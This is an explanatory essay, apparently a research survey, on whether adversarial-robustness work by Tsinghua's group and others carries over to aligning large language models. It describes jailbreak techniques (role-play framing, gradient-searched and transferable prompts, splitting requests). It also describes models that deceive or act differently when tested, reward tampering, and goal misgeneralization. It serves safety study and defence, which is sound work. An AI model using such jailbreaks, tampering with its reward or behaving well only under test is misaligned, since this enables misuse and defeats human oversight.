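# Does expertise in adversarial robustness transfer to frontier AI alignment? The case of the Tsinghua group

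## Adversarial robustness, the Tsinghua group and what "transfer" means

Adversarial robustness is the study of how machine learning systems fail when someone chooses their inputs to make them fail. It developed around image classifiers, which label pictures. Frontier AI alignment is the attempt to make the most capable AI systems, today mostly large language models, pursue the aims their developers intend, including in situations the developers did not foresee. A number of researchers have moved from the older field to the newer one. A group at Tsinghua University in Beijing and its spin-off company RealAI did so publicly, which makes them a good case for asking how much of the old expertise is useful in the new work.

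The hope that work on adversarial robustness would help with alignment dates back to at least 2017, when OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* presented it as a concrete safety problem that researchers could work on immediately, and as a way to get "some traction" on the harder problem of controlling systems more intelligent than people. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) instead listed robustness, monitoring, alignment and the hazards of deployment as separate problems, each with its own research agenda. Nicholas Carlini had spent years breaking image classifiers by then, so ignorance of robustness does not explain the separation.

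### From a panda to a formula

An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen or altered to make a model fail. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that a hardly perceptible change to a picture could make a network mislabel it, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the field its standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They worked out whether raising or lowering each pixel value in a photograph of a panda would increase the error of GoogLeNet, a well-known classifier. They then shifted each value in that direction by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The picture looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet now labelled it a gibbon with high confidence.

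Their explanation was mostly arithmetic. Suppose a unit in the network adds up *n* inputs, with weights of average size *m*. Changing every input by ε, in the direction set by the sign of its weight, moves the sum by ε × *m* × *n*. ε stays invisible however large the picture is, but *n* grows with the picture, so many invisible changes add up to a large change in the sum. The weakness has not gone away. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a theoretical paper whose title gives its result.

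How serious such a failure is depends on what the attacker may do. A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, what they may change and what counts as success. In the panda case, success might mean any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or the label "gibbon" in particular (a targeted attack). The attacker might have the model's full parameters (white-box access) or might only be able to send it pictures and read its answers (black-box access). They might be allowed to change each pixel value by at most ε.

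Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, insist on such a statement because without one nobody could prove a claimed defence wrong. They also insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence, and see very little value in tests that omit them. They want worst-case evaluation, which searches for the most damaging behaviour a model can show, whereas ordinary testing averages over typical inputs. They admit that the small-change rule is a convenience. Someone disguising malware does not care whether the file resembles a harmless one, as long as it still does its damage and gets past the detector.

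The obvious remedy is to train on the failures. Adversarial training means training a model on inputs that someone searched for because they make it fail. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a single problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

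In this formula, *x* is an input, such as a picture, and *y* is its correct label. The symbol δ is a change to the picture, and 𝒮 is the set of changes the threat model allows. The loss *L* is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The inner "max" means finding the allowed change that raises the loss most. The 𝔼 averages that worst loss over pictures and labels drawn from 𝒟, the distribution of data the model has to handle. The outer "min" means choosing the parameters that make this average as small as possible.

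In practice, the training program alternates between attacking the model and updating it. It moves a picture in several small steps in the direction that raises the loss, pulls it back whenever a step leaves 𝒮, and then adjusts the parameters so that the model does better on the altered picture. Mądry and colleagues' best model kept an accuracy above 89% under their strongest attacks on handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. If the inner maximum in the formula is small, no change in 𝒮 will fool the model, including changes nobody has thought of. This is a stronger guarantee than a good score on known attacks, but it doesn't cover changes outside 𝒮.

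### Four problems from alignment

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. For example, if a model refuses to explain how to get into a locked house, the user might ask it to play a burglar in a novel who explains his methods. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) reports two causes that earlier researchers suggested for why jailbreaks work: a conflict between doing the task and obeying the safety rule, and safety training that doesn't cover every subject in which the model is competent.

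Goal misgeneralization happens when a model keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the researchers trained an agent on a video game in which the coin stood at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent avoided enemies as skilfully as before but missed the coin and carried on to the end. Shah, Varma and colleagues count this as a specific kind of robustness failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). "Robustness" therefore includes failures that involve no attacker, and we can't tell from the word alone whether a problem belongs to adversarial robustness or to alignment.

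A model is deceptive when it misleads its developers or users about its behaviour, abilities or aims. For example, a coding assistant might follow every rule when a task looks like a test and cut corners when it looks like ordinary work. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's account of the official report of that name, relays the finding that some models can already tell evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly.

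Oversight means judging and correcting a model's behaviour, including when its output is too hard for people to check directly, such as a program too long for the manager approving it to read. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review written for governments, describes a study in which researchers trained models to maximise human approval of their answers to especially hard questions. The models did not become more accurate, but their mistakes became harder for people to spot.

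These problems overlap. *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (2025) points out that a jailbreak can succeed either because the model never properly learned the safety goal or because its good behaviour depended on signs that someone was watching. If a new defence raised the refusal rate, a developer still would not know which explanation was true.

Still, the min-max formula helps to show how much each problem differs from the panda example. It requires a known set 𝒮 of possible changes and a loss *L* that is high whenever the model does wrong. For a jailbreak the loss is fairly easy to state, since the model should have refused, but nobody can write down 𝒮 when the attacker may type anything. In the coin game the reward was correct throughout and there was no attacker, but training never separated "reach the coin" from "go right". With deception and oversight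 the loss is in doubt, because a person, or a judge (any model that scores or checks another model's output), may give a bad answer a good mark. *Position* (2025), subtitled "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress", argues more generally that with language models the field has taken on problems that are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the image problems it had not finished solving.

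### The Tsinghua group

The Tsinghua group consists of researchers who trained in or work with Jun Zhu's machine-learning laboratory, including those at RealAI. It became known for an attack introduced in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017; presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2018). The researchers wanted to alter pictures using one model so that the pictures would also fool models the attacker could not inspect. Plain step-by-step attacks fit the first model too closely, so the researchers made each step keep part of the direction of earlier ones. Pictures made this way against Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 48.8% of the time, up from 22.8% without momentum. The method won both attack competitions at the NIPS conference in 2017, and *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) still builds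 on it.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) then ran 15 attacks against 16 defences. Tsinghua now lists this CVPR 2020 benchmark as ARES. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) kept the name for a larger successor with 55 models. One of the 2019 authors worked at RealAI, so the company existed by December 2019.

The group later worked on language models. MultiTrust (2024) benchmarks the trustworthiness of models that handle pictures as well as text. STAIR trains a model to reason about safety before it answers. RealSafe-R1 (2025) is a set of DeepSeek's reasoning models that Tsinghua and RealAI retrained to refuse harmful requests.

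Yinpeng Dong's career followed the same path. According to his Tsinghua University faculty page, *Yinpeng Dong*, he completed his doctorate under Zhu in 2022 and became an assistant professor in 2025. The page lists his work on the momentum attack, ARES, MultiTrust and, most recently, the safety alignment of large models.

### What could carry over

The claim that expertise transfers is too loose to test, because "expertise" could mean techniques, standards of evaluation, institutions or the researchers' own skill. Any of these might carry over from image classifiers to alignment without the others.

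A technique is a procedure that a stranger could run from the paper alone, such as the momentum attack or min-max training. To show that one transfers, somebody has to run it on the new problem and get better results than a sensible alternative. For adversarial training, this would mean taking two copies of a language model, training one on failures found by deliberate search, giving the other the same amount of ordinary safety training, and testing both on failures that neither has seen. It also matters how different the new problem is from the old one. Dong's page credits this line of attack with the first break of commercial multimodal models such as GPT-4o and Gemini. If that is right, a technique did transfer, but only from fooling one model that reads pictures to fooling another, which is no evidence about a model that hides its mistakes.

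*RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows why the technique's transfer needs to be checked separately from the team's. In this work, robustness researchers told DeepSeek-R1 to refuse wherever it detected a clear risk, collected 15,000 of the resulting refusals with their reasoning, and trained smaller models to imitate them. A third of the requests were jailbreak prompts, but the training never searches for the worst input against the current model, a search that is the central technique in adversarial robustness. The researchers drew their approach from deliberative alignment, a method in which a model reasons over written safety policies. They also tested the trained models against jailbreak attacks.

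That testing belongs under standards of evaluation, the rules about what counts as evidence. In the 2019 benchmark's image tests, a defence called TRADES held up better than standard adversarial training when the attacker could change pixel values by up to 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 1), but worse when the limit was 0.15. Either result alone would be too little evidence to say which defence is better, which is why Dong and colleagues ask for the whole curve of results across attack strengths.

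If a standard has transferred, it should have the same kind of effect on language-model research, such as reversing a ranking or exposing a defence that looked sound until someone attacked it with knowledge of how it worked. Using the phrase "threat model" in an introduction would not be enough. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) does try to bring over the substance, with questions about what an attacker knows, what limits apply and how much computation the attack needs. The limits are difficult to carry over because researchers have no agreed ε for a paragraph of English.

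Institutions are what remains when a researcher leaves, such as benchmarks, companies and competitions. Tsinghua has all of these, including a contest, the AI Security Challenger Program, that grew out of the group's testing platforms. It would be good evidence of transfer if other developers ran such a benchmark before releasing a model, or if contest entries exposed failures that somebody then fixed. According to Dong's page, OpenAI used the group's attack work to evaluate the robustness of its o1 model, which is close to this kind of evidence. Confirmation from OpenAI would be stronger evidence than the 3,600 citations the page also lists. Even then, we would need to know what the institution passed on, because a company can supply alignment research with staff and computers without its experience of adversarial examples making any difference.

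The researcher's own skill is the hardest to define. Carlini and colleagues describe part of it when they ask people who have just built a defence to change their frame of mind completely and try as hard as they can to break it. A direct test would be to give researchers with and without a background in robustness the same model, with a planted flaw, and equal time, then compare how many in each group find the flaw. A long record of finding failures that others missed would be weaker evidence, but much easier to get.

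A change of topic is hardly evidence that a researcher's expertise transferred. We would expect Dong to move from adversarial images to the alignment of large models whether or not the earlier skill helped, because language models have drawn money and students from across machine learning. An able researcher would probably have done well with them after almost any training.

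## The argument that preparing for an attacker covers other failures

One theoretical reason to expect transfer doesn't depend on anyone's career. Nicholas Carlini gave it in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a short talk to alignment researchers in which he called himself a computer security person and probably one of the least knowledgeable people in the room about alignment. He was explaining why he thinks about attackers even when nobody is attacking. He argued that if an adversary tries to make something happen and can't, it won't happen by chance either, because otherwise the adversary would have succeeded. For example, if a malicious person can't get a model to deceive its user, Carlini thinks the model won't discover how to do so by accident.

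If he is right, people who have spent a decade searching for failures on purpose already have a method for finding the accidental ones.

### Chance and the worst case

Carlini and colleagues had published this argument in 2019 with a numerical example. Suppose a system fails one time in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, so the system will almost always appear never to fail. The tester would need about 700 million random inputs for an even chance of seeing one. An attacker instead searches for the failure directly, as Goodfellow and colleagues did with the panda.

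The formal version is short. Let *L*(*x*) be the model's loss on an input *x*. Let *S* be a set of whole inputs, where the min-max formula had a set of changes, and let *P* be any probability distribution that produces only inputs in *S*. Then

$$\max_{x\in S} L(x)\ \ \ge\ \ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,[L(x)]$$

The left side is the loss on the worst input in *S*, and the right side is the average loss over inputs drawn from *P*. The inequality always holds because an average can't be larger than the largest value being averaged. If *L* is 1 when the model fails and 0 when it doesn't, then a maximum of 0 means the failure rate is 0 under every such *P*.

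A bank might put a language model on its website and want it never to tell one customer another customer's balance. If no message of up to 1,000 words can make the model do so, the bank doesn't need to predict who will send such messages or what they will say. Such a guarantee is attractive for alignment, where developers have to worry about situations they did not foresee.

A high maximum doesn't imply a high average. If somebody finds one strange message that makes the model reveal a balance, the maximum is 1, but the average over real customers may still be one in a billion.

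Image researchers also measure something slightly weaker than this maximum, because the min-max formula averages the worst case over pictures drawn from 𝒟. Even a perfect score would give no guarantee for a kind of picture that 𝒟 never produces.

### Inputs outside the set

The argument holds only if *S* contains the inputs the model meets in use. The coin game shows how easily this condition can fail. Suppose a tester searches for the level on which the agent does worst, but only among levels with the coin at the right-hand end. However cleverly they rearrange the enemies, the agent will still tend to reach the coin, so they won't discover that it misses the coin when the coin is moved. Even a crude search would have found this failure if the tester had included other coin positions in *S*. The tester lacked the idea of moving the coin, rather than skill at attacking.

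A model that never fails inside *S* can fail on at most a share *q* of the inputs it receives in use, where *q* is the share that falls outside *S*. But *q* depends on future inputs, so nobody knows it in advance.

A developer could avoid the problem by making *S* enormous, for example by including every text that fits into the model's input. The premise then holds almost trivially, but keeping the maximum low becomes much harder. Researchers working on images instead kept *S* small. Carlini and colleagues accept that a classifier that withstands tiny pixel changes may still fail under more realistic attacks, but they say that one that fails on tiny changes will almost certainly fail on the realistic ones too.

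The inequality also applies to one fixed model. *Position* points out that attackers on language models may now retrain the model or cut parts out of it. This changes *L*, so a bound on the old model need not hold for the new one.

### Failures that nobody recognizes

In the 2019 paper, the adversary tries to make a system misbehave "according to some definition". The definition matters because an attacker can only search for failures that they, or their program, can tell apart from successes.

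Carlini said in his talk that he didn't know how to write a mathematical function that equals 1 whenever a model gives instructions for building a bomb and 0 otherwise. Researchers instead use a stand-in, such as the probability that the answer begins "Sure, here is how to build a bomb". He said that this sometimes works but doesn't guarantee that no other wording would get the instructions out. According to *Position*, non-experts also find it hard to judge whether a model's instructions would produce a working bomb.

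If the search uses a judge's score in place of the true loss, the inequality still holds, but it limits only the average of the judge's score. If the judge overlooks some kind of failure, the model can fail in that way repeatedly while the maximum stays at 0. This matters most when the search finds no failures, because a person can read the apparent failures it does find and discard false alarms, but nobody reads the failures the judge missed.

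### Searches that come back empty

Nobody computes the maximum loss for a large model. Researchers run an attack instead, and the loss on the worst input it finds is a lower bound on the maximum. The average loss in use is also at most the maximum, but it can be higher or lower than the loss the attack found. So a failed attack does not logically limit how often the model fails by chance.

A certificate is a proof that no input in *S* can push the loss above some number *U*. One way to get one is interval bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, the range in which each number inside the network must stay while the pixels vary within their limits. If the correct label still scores highest at the worst ends of those ranges, no allowed change can make the classifier mislabel the image. This method depends on having limits for the pixels, and *Position* offers little hope of defences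 with such foundations for language models.

Without a certificate, a failed search is still evidence that a model lacks a flaw, and the evidence is stronger when the searcher is better at finding such flaws. Say a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain flaw, and hires a team that finds such flaws 95% of the time when they exist. If the team finds nothing, the probability of the flaw drops to about 5%. If the team finds such flaws only 30% of the time, the probability drops to about 41%.

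The better kind of team exists for image classifiers. Carlini said he can tell within two days whether a defence works, and in the same talk he showed a published defence failing after he changed one character of the attack code. Such quick tests are possible because an attacker can use the classifier's training method to adjust the picture instead of the parameters. This surprised him as a security researcher, because nobody can search an ordinary compiled program for bugs that way.

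Carlini doesn't think anyone can do the same for a language-model defence. Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, had asked whether text might be easier to defend than images. Carlini agreed that it might, because a text model chooses among perhaps a hundred thousand possible tokens (words or pieces of words) at each position, while an image has about a million continuous values. But he worried that somebody might solve the problem and he would have no way of knowing.

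### Four assumptions of the image problem

Research on adversarial pictures could come close to meeting these conditions because of how the researchers set up the problem. An outsider attacks the model. Everyone knows the correct answer, since an altered picture of a panda still shows a panda. The researchers specify which inputs are allowed, and a program can detect failure by comparing two labels. The table shows how far four alignment problems share these features.

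| Problem | Outside attacker | Known correct answer | Specified set of inputs | Automatic check of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial picture | Yes | Yes, the original label | Yes, changes up to ε | Yes |
| Jailbreak | Yes, the user | Roughly: refuse, but "harmful" has no formal definition | No, any text | Partly, by judges that make mistakes |
| Goal misgeneralization | Not needed | Yes in the coin game, often vague elsewhere | No, someone must guess what may change | Yes in the coin game, often not elsewhere |
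| Deception | Not needed; the model itself misleads | Often, if people could see what the model knows | No, test inputs may differ from real ones | No, a good deception passes the check |
| Oversight of superhuman work | Not needed | No, people can't work it out | Sometimes, if the tasks are fixed | No |

*Position* argues for the jailbreak entries at length, and the other entries follow from the nature of the problems. It also considers the view that jailbreaks are the easier problem, because a classifier must get every context right, saying "guacamole" for guacamole and never for a cat, whereas a chatbot could simply never explain how to build explosives. But a user can split the request into innocent-looking questions and combine the answers, in which case no single answer is a failure.

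The coin game is closer to the image problem than jailbreaks are, because it is clear what the agent should have done and the game can record whether it touched the coin. The game has no attacker, but a tester can take that role. These advantages shrink in less artificial cases. For example, if an assistant has learned to arrange meetings to suit whoever wrote last, its developer may never have decided whose convenience should count.

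The argument fits deception less well, for a reason that Carlini's own example obscures. He compares an adversary with chance, but a model that behaves well only when it believes it is being tested isn't failing by chance, and no outsider needs to provoke it. Every input the tester tries is part of a test, so if the model can tell tests from real use, real use stays outside *S* however long the search continues. More attack skill would help only if it were used to make test inputs that the model can't distinguish from real ones.

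With superhuman work, the difficulty arises before any search can begin. The manager who can't read the program can't tell whether it is right, so there is no loss to maximize.

### Carlini's warning

Carlini's talk presented his field, adversarial robustness, as a cautionary tale for alignment researchers, not to recruit them to it. Its researchers had written over nine thousand papers in ten years on telling a cat from guacamole, a problem any five-year-old can solve. In 2020, the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, seemed to be rising in a roughly straight line, and he was fairly optimistic. If the trend had continued, accuracy would have reached about 90% by the time he spoke, but it levelled off.

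He advised against choosing a problem that is "a strict superset" of adversarial examples, because "if it is, you're going to lose." Nobody can solve such a problem without also solving adversarial examples.

This is hard to reconcile with his argument about chance. A low maximum would be very valuable, but the people who know most about the subject couldn't achieve one for small photographs. If a safety plan requires that no input can make a model misbehave, and the model reads images, the plan depends on solving that still-unsolved problem. Carlini said there are lots of ways to choose differently, though he named none. One would be to limit what a bad output can do, for example by using the model only to sort a hospital's incoming post, where a successful attack would put a letter in the wrong tray.

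*Position*, which Carlini co-authored, recommends that researchers who want scientific understanding work on small formal problems, because if they can't solve those, they have little hope of solving the vague ones. It mentions jailbreaks restricted to a fixed-length prefix as a possible toy problem. This is compatible with the warning, since it can make sense to study a problem for years without relying on its solution for anyone's safety.

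### Does alignment need adversarial robustness at all?

The easiest way to follow Carlini's advice would be to show that a system can be aligned without being adversarially robust. People were already arguing about this in 2019 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of alignment happens. A post there, *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, argues for a security standard. Most engineers don't build things that look for their own weak points, but AI researchers are trying to build powerful optimizers, systems that search for ways to reach a goal, and one with a slightly wrong goal might search for gaps in its own safeguards. The post compares this to a prison where prisoners are digging a tunnel in one office block and will dig in the next block if the guards start watching the first.

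Rohin Shah, who later led the work on *Goal Misgeneralization*, objected in the discussion of *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* that "we can just not build powerful adversarial optimizers." He would rather make sure that AI systems are trying to do what people want, which researchers call intent alignment. Such a system has no reason to search for weaknesses. He said it needs a very low failure rate, but without an adversary working against it. In terms of the inequality, he wants a low average rather than the low maximum proposed in the post.

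He conceded that a developer who relies on a detector to stop adversarial systems from arising needs great confidence in it, since one random miss could produce an adversary that is hard to correct. He also assumed that AI abilities would grow gradually, and said that a sudden jump would make him much less optimistic.

Another participant then explained the position of Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long worked on alignment theory. Yudkowsky agrees that nobody should build a powerful system that works against its makers, but he doesn't think this is easy to avoid. He thinks the trouble starts with very strong search for loopholes, and that hostility is a likely consequence of getting that wrong. Shah accepted that everyone in the discussion wanted to avoid creating an adversary in the first place. They still disagreed about how much extra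 work it would take to be safe without assuming that avoiding one is easy.

A made-up calculation shows why strong search matters even if nothing is hostile. Suppose an AI system picks plans by a score, and one plan in a million is terrible but scored as excellent. Someone who considers ten random plans has a 1 in 100,000 chance of encountering such a plan. A system that considers ten million has a better than 99.99% chance, and it will then choose a terrible plan because of its high score. The score's average error over the old *P* is still low, but that no longer protects against terrible plans, because the search has moved *P* towards the places where the score is wrong.

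Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks this picture describes a badly designed agent. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". An agent that cares only about how many diamonds an expert thinks a plan will produce has a reason to look for plans that fool the expert. Similarly, a man who wants his doctor to call him healthy, rather than to be healthy, has a motive to tamper with his blood test. Turner would train an agent to care about the diamonds themselves.

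This is a good reply to the idea that every capable agent must attack its own standards, but it leaves open whether training produces the first man or the second. It also doesn't address errors in what the agent has learned to want. An agent with a slightly wrong concept of a diamond might come across something easier to get that fits the concept, without ever setting out to cheat. How often that happens would depend on how widely the agent searches and how different its new surroundings are, which would have to be measured in trained systems.

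Carlsmith's recent essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* comes closest to settling what the standard should be. He notes that image classifiers are reliable enough for many practical uses even though they misclassify adversarial examples that wouldn't fool a person. A safe AI, he argues, has to behave safely on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, meaning those that give it a chance to go rogue. Developers can also reduce those chances by restricting what the system can do. In effect, this makes *S* smaller, so that a low maximum over it becomes achievable.

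Carlsmith admits that this gets harder when an AI pursues long-term goals under rules, because in pursuing those goals it tends to find holes in the rules. For example, an AI that is unwilling to lie may find a way to seize power without lying.

Shah, Turner and Carlsmith are right that alignment doesn't require a system to behave acceptably on every possible input. An aligned chatbot can still be fooled. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) concedes this and focuses mainly on attacks against the models that help to align the main one. But the weaker standard is enough only while inputs that cause failures are rare, and both hostile users and the system's own search can make them common. In either case, alignment requires some adversarial robustness.

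### The Hammer and the Nuke

*The Hammer and the Nuke*, an anonymous and unreviewed blog post, attempts a formal answer. The hammer is a human attacker with modest tools, such as stickers to put on a stop sign. The nuke is a very capable AI whose own search finds ways to tamper with its reward. This tampering is usually called wireheading. The agent raises its recorded reward by interfering with the record instead of doing the task.

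The post writes the reward that the agent observes as *R* + ν, where *R* is the reward for the task and ν is the error that tampering introduces. Earlier research on reward poisoning looked for a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that does well even when an enemy picks the worst ν from a set 𝒩 of possible errors:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{N}}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,(R_t+\nu_t)\Big]$$

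The sum runs over time steps *t*, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With wireheading, the agent picks the ν it likes best:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \max_{\nu\in\mathcal{N}_\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,(R_t+\nu_t)\Big]$$

Here 𝒩<sub>π</sub> contains only the tampering that the agent's own actions can bring about, and the "min" has become a "max". For example, if a cleaning robot reads its reward from a counter, training against the worst ν teaches it to keep cleaning when a vandal turns the counter down, but gives it no reason to refrain from turning the counter up itself. The post concludes that worst-case robustness doesn't transfer to this problem, and it counts adversarial training among the methods that don't address it.

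The post claims that another property, tampering invariance, does transfer. A policy is tampering-invariant if it chooses the same actions whatever state the reward channel is in. The robot would clean the same way whether the counter read zero or a million. According to the post, such an agent gains nothing by tampering, so the useful robustness research is the work that certifies this invariance, including interval bound propagation.

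That step doesn't follow. A robot could walk to the counter and turn it up every morning without looking at the reading. Its actions would never depend on the reading, so it would satisfy the definition while wireheading every day. Training on the observed reward would favour this robot. It is also unclear why anyone would need certified methods here, since in a simple case a developer could get the same invariance by not showing the robot the counter.

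The post lists several of its own gaps. Even an agent that never tampers would pursue *R*, which is only a stand-in for what people want. Nobody knows how to specify which physical states belong to the reward channel. The model also doesn't cover an agent that rewrites its own parameters or builds a successor. These gaps include most of goal misgeneralization, deception and oversight.

The negative half of the post's argument still holds, because it depends only on the difference between "min" and "max". Preparing a system for someone who wants it to do badly doesn't prepare it for errors that work in its favour. The Tsinghua group's best-known work, from the momentum attack to ARES, is about preparing for attackers, so it should be most directly useful where there is a real attacker, as with jailbreaks.

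## Jailbreak defence

Help with jailbreak defence would be valuable even if it did nothing for the rest of alignment. O'Gara makes this claim in the title of an essay, *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse*. The claim requires no theory about deceptive models or wrong goals, only a model that knows enough to help make a chemical weapon and a person who wants to make one. FAR.AI, a Berkeley nonprofit, notes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that people have already used models to help plan terrorist attacks and design explosive devices. It adds that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try several others, so everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest capable model within reach.

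### Searching text instead of pixels

An image attack and a jailbreak can come from the same kind of search. The attacker tries an input, measures how close the model came to failing and keeps the changes that helped. Carlini co-wrote *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) cites as an example of gradient-based jailbreaking. As the 2023 paper's title indicates, a prompt found on one model can also work on others. An attacker can therefore search on a model they control and try the result on one they can't inspect, as the Tsinghua group did with images in the momentum attack.

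Searching for adversarial inputs is harder in text than in images. An attacker can raise a pixel value by 0.007 but can't move a word slightly towards another word. The gradient shows which way to change every pixel in an image, but it is only a rough guide to which word to swap, so the attacker has to test the swap to see whether it helps. Text also has no agreed limit ε on the size of a change, so the defender has no definite set of prompts to train against.

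Researchers don't agree on when a jailbreak has succeeded. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave attackers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models graded each answer against a list of criteria, and an answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as well as an unprotected model's. They classed an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got harmful answers to at least six of the eight questions. FAR.AI looks for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. An attack that worked on six questions out of eight would meet the first threshold but not the second. Irpan and colleagues check only whether the model refused, not whether its answer was useful.

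Jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, which helps the defender. An image attacker who wants a wrong label has no comparable problem. Cunningham and colleagues measured the effect with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of them correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that reduces accuracy less.

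### Training on attacks

Adversarial training is the defence that comes most directly from robustness research. A developer collects prompts that make the current model misbehave, pairs them with the responses it should have given, and trains on the pairs. Attackers then look for new prompts, and the developer repeats the process. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes this as effective but imperfect. Developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, which leads to a "cat and mouse" game. One crowd-sourced project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

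The inner maximum in the min-max formula is taken over every allowed change to the input. With jailbreaks, the developer trains on the attacks people or programs have found so far, which may be far from the worst. The outer minimisation carries over well, but the inner maximum, which provided the guarantee, does not. Latent adversarial training recovers some of this structure by searching over changes to the model's internal activations instead of its input text.

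Circuit breakers also work on activations, the numbers a model computes between reading a prompt and producing an answer. Irpan and colleagues describe the method as using labelled examples of harmful and harmless content to train a model so that activations leading towards harmful output get scrambled. A successful circuit breaker would stop the harmful answer whatever prompt led to it, so nobody would need to list the prompts. Unlike adversarial training, the method has no inner search for the worst input. It is linked to robustness research through its inventors, several of whom, including Andy Zou and Zico Kolter, had worked with Carlini on the 2023 attack. Their experience of attacking models may well have led them to the idea.

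### Flattery and jailbreaks as one problem

Alexander Turner and Rohin Shah, two of those who doubted that alignment needs worst-case robustness, later worked with Irpan on a jailbreak defence. It also applies to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. For example, a model that would otherwise answer that 2 + 2 is 4 may choose 5 when the user says they like that answer. In both jailbreaks and sycophancy, a part of the prompt that should be irrelevant changes the response. Irpan and colleagues therefore train the model for invariance, so that it responds in the same way with or without that part.

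They begin with a clean prompt that the model handles well and record its response. Then they add the jailbreak text or the user's opinion and train the model to give the recorded response to this wrapped prompt. A second version of the method matches activations instead of words, by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}})-h_{\theta_0,t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

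Here *h* is the activations at position *t* in the prompt and layer *l*. The model's parameters are θ, and θ₀ is their value before this training. The average covers all layers and the positions at the end of the prompt where the clean and wrapped texts are identical.

Matching words worked much better against jailbreaks than matching activations. It cut the share of attacks that succeeded against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test set and from 47.2% to 8.4% on another, while matching activations reduced the same rates only to 52.2% and 24.0%. But the model trained to match words also answered fewer harmless questions that look harmful: 73.1% of one such set, down from 98.1%. The model trained to match activations still answered 95.2%. Irpan and colleagues expect adding harmless examples to the training data to fix this, but left them out to compare the methods in isolation.

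The benefit for sycophancy was smaller on Gemini, which already resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86.0% of the time and reached 89.2% after training on words. A smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, improved from 62.1% to 74.0%. The researchers trained separately against sycophancy and against jailbreaks, so the results show that one recipe works on both problems, but not whether training against sycophancy also makes a model harder to jailbreak.

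Irpan and colleagues' method is closer to adversarial training than their description suggests. They say it needs no adversarial optimization and trace it to earlier work on consistency, such as training image networks to respond similarly to rotated copies of a picture. For the jailbreak experiments, however, they kept only cases where the model refused the clean prompt and answered the wrapped one, 830 to 1,330 per model. They therefore chose training inputs because those inputs made the model fail, but they chose them once, from a prepared pool, and didn't attack the model again as it improved. The tests included jailbreaks unlike those in training, but none designed to defeat the trained model.

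This is still the best evidence that an idea from robustness can help where there is no attacker, since a user who states a wrong opinion may be sincere. But the model copies its own behaviour on clean prompts, so if that behaviour is bad, the training makes it consistently bad.

### STAIR

The Tsinghua group's own defences start from a different explanation of why jailbreaks work. *STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse by instinct, so a jailbreak that gets the model past the first few words, where it would normally refuse, gets the rest of the answer too. The method aims to make the model consider a request's risks before replying.

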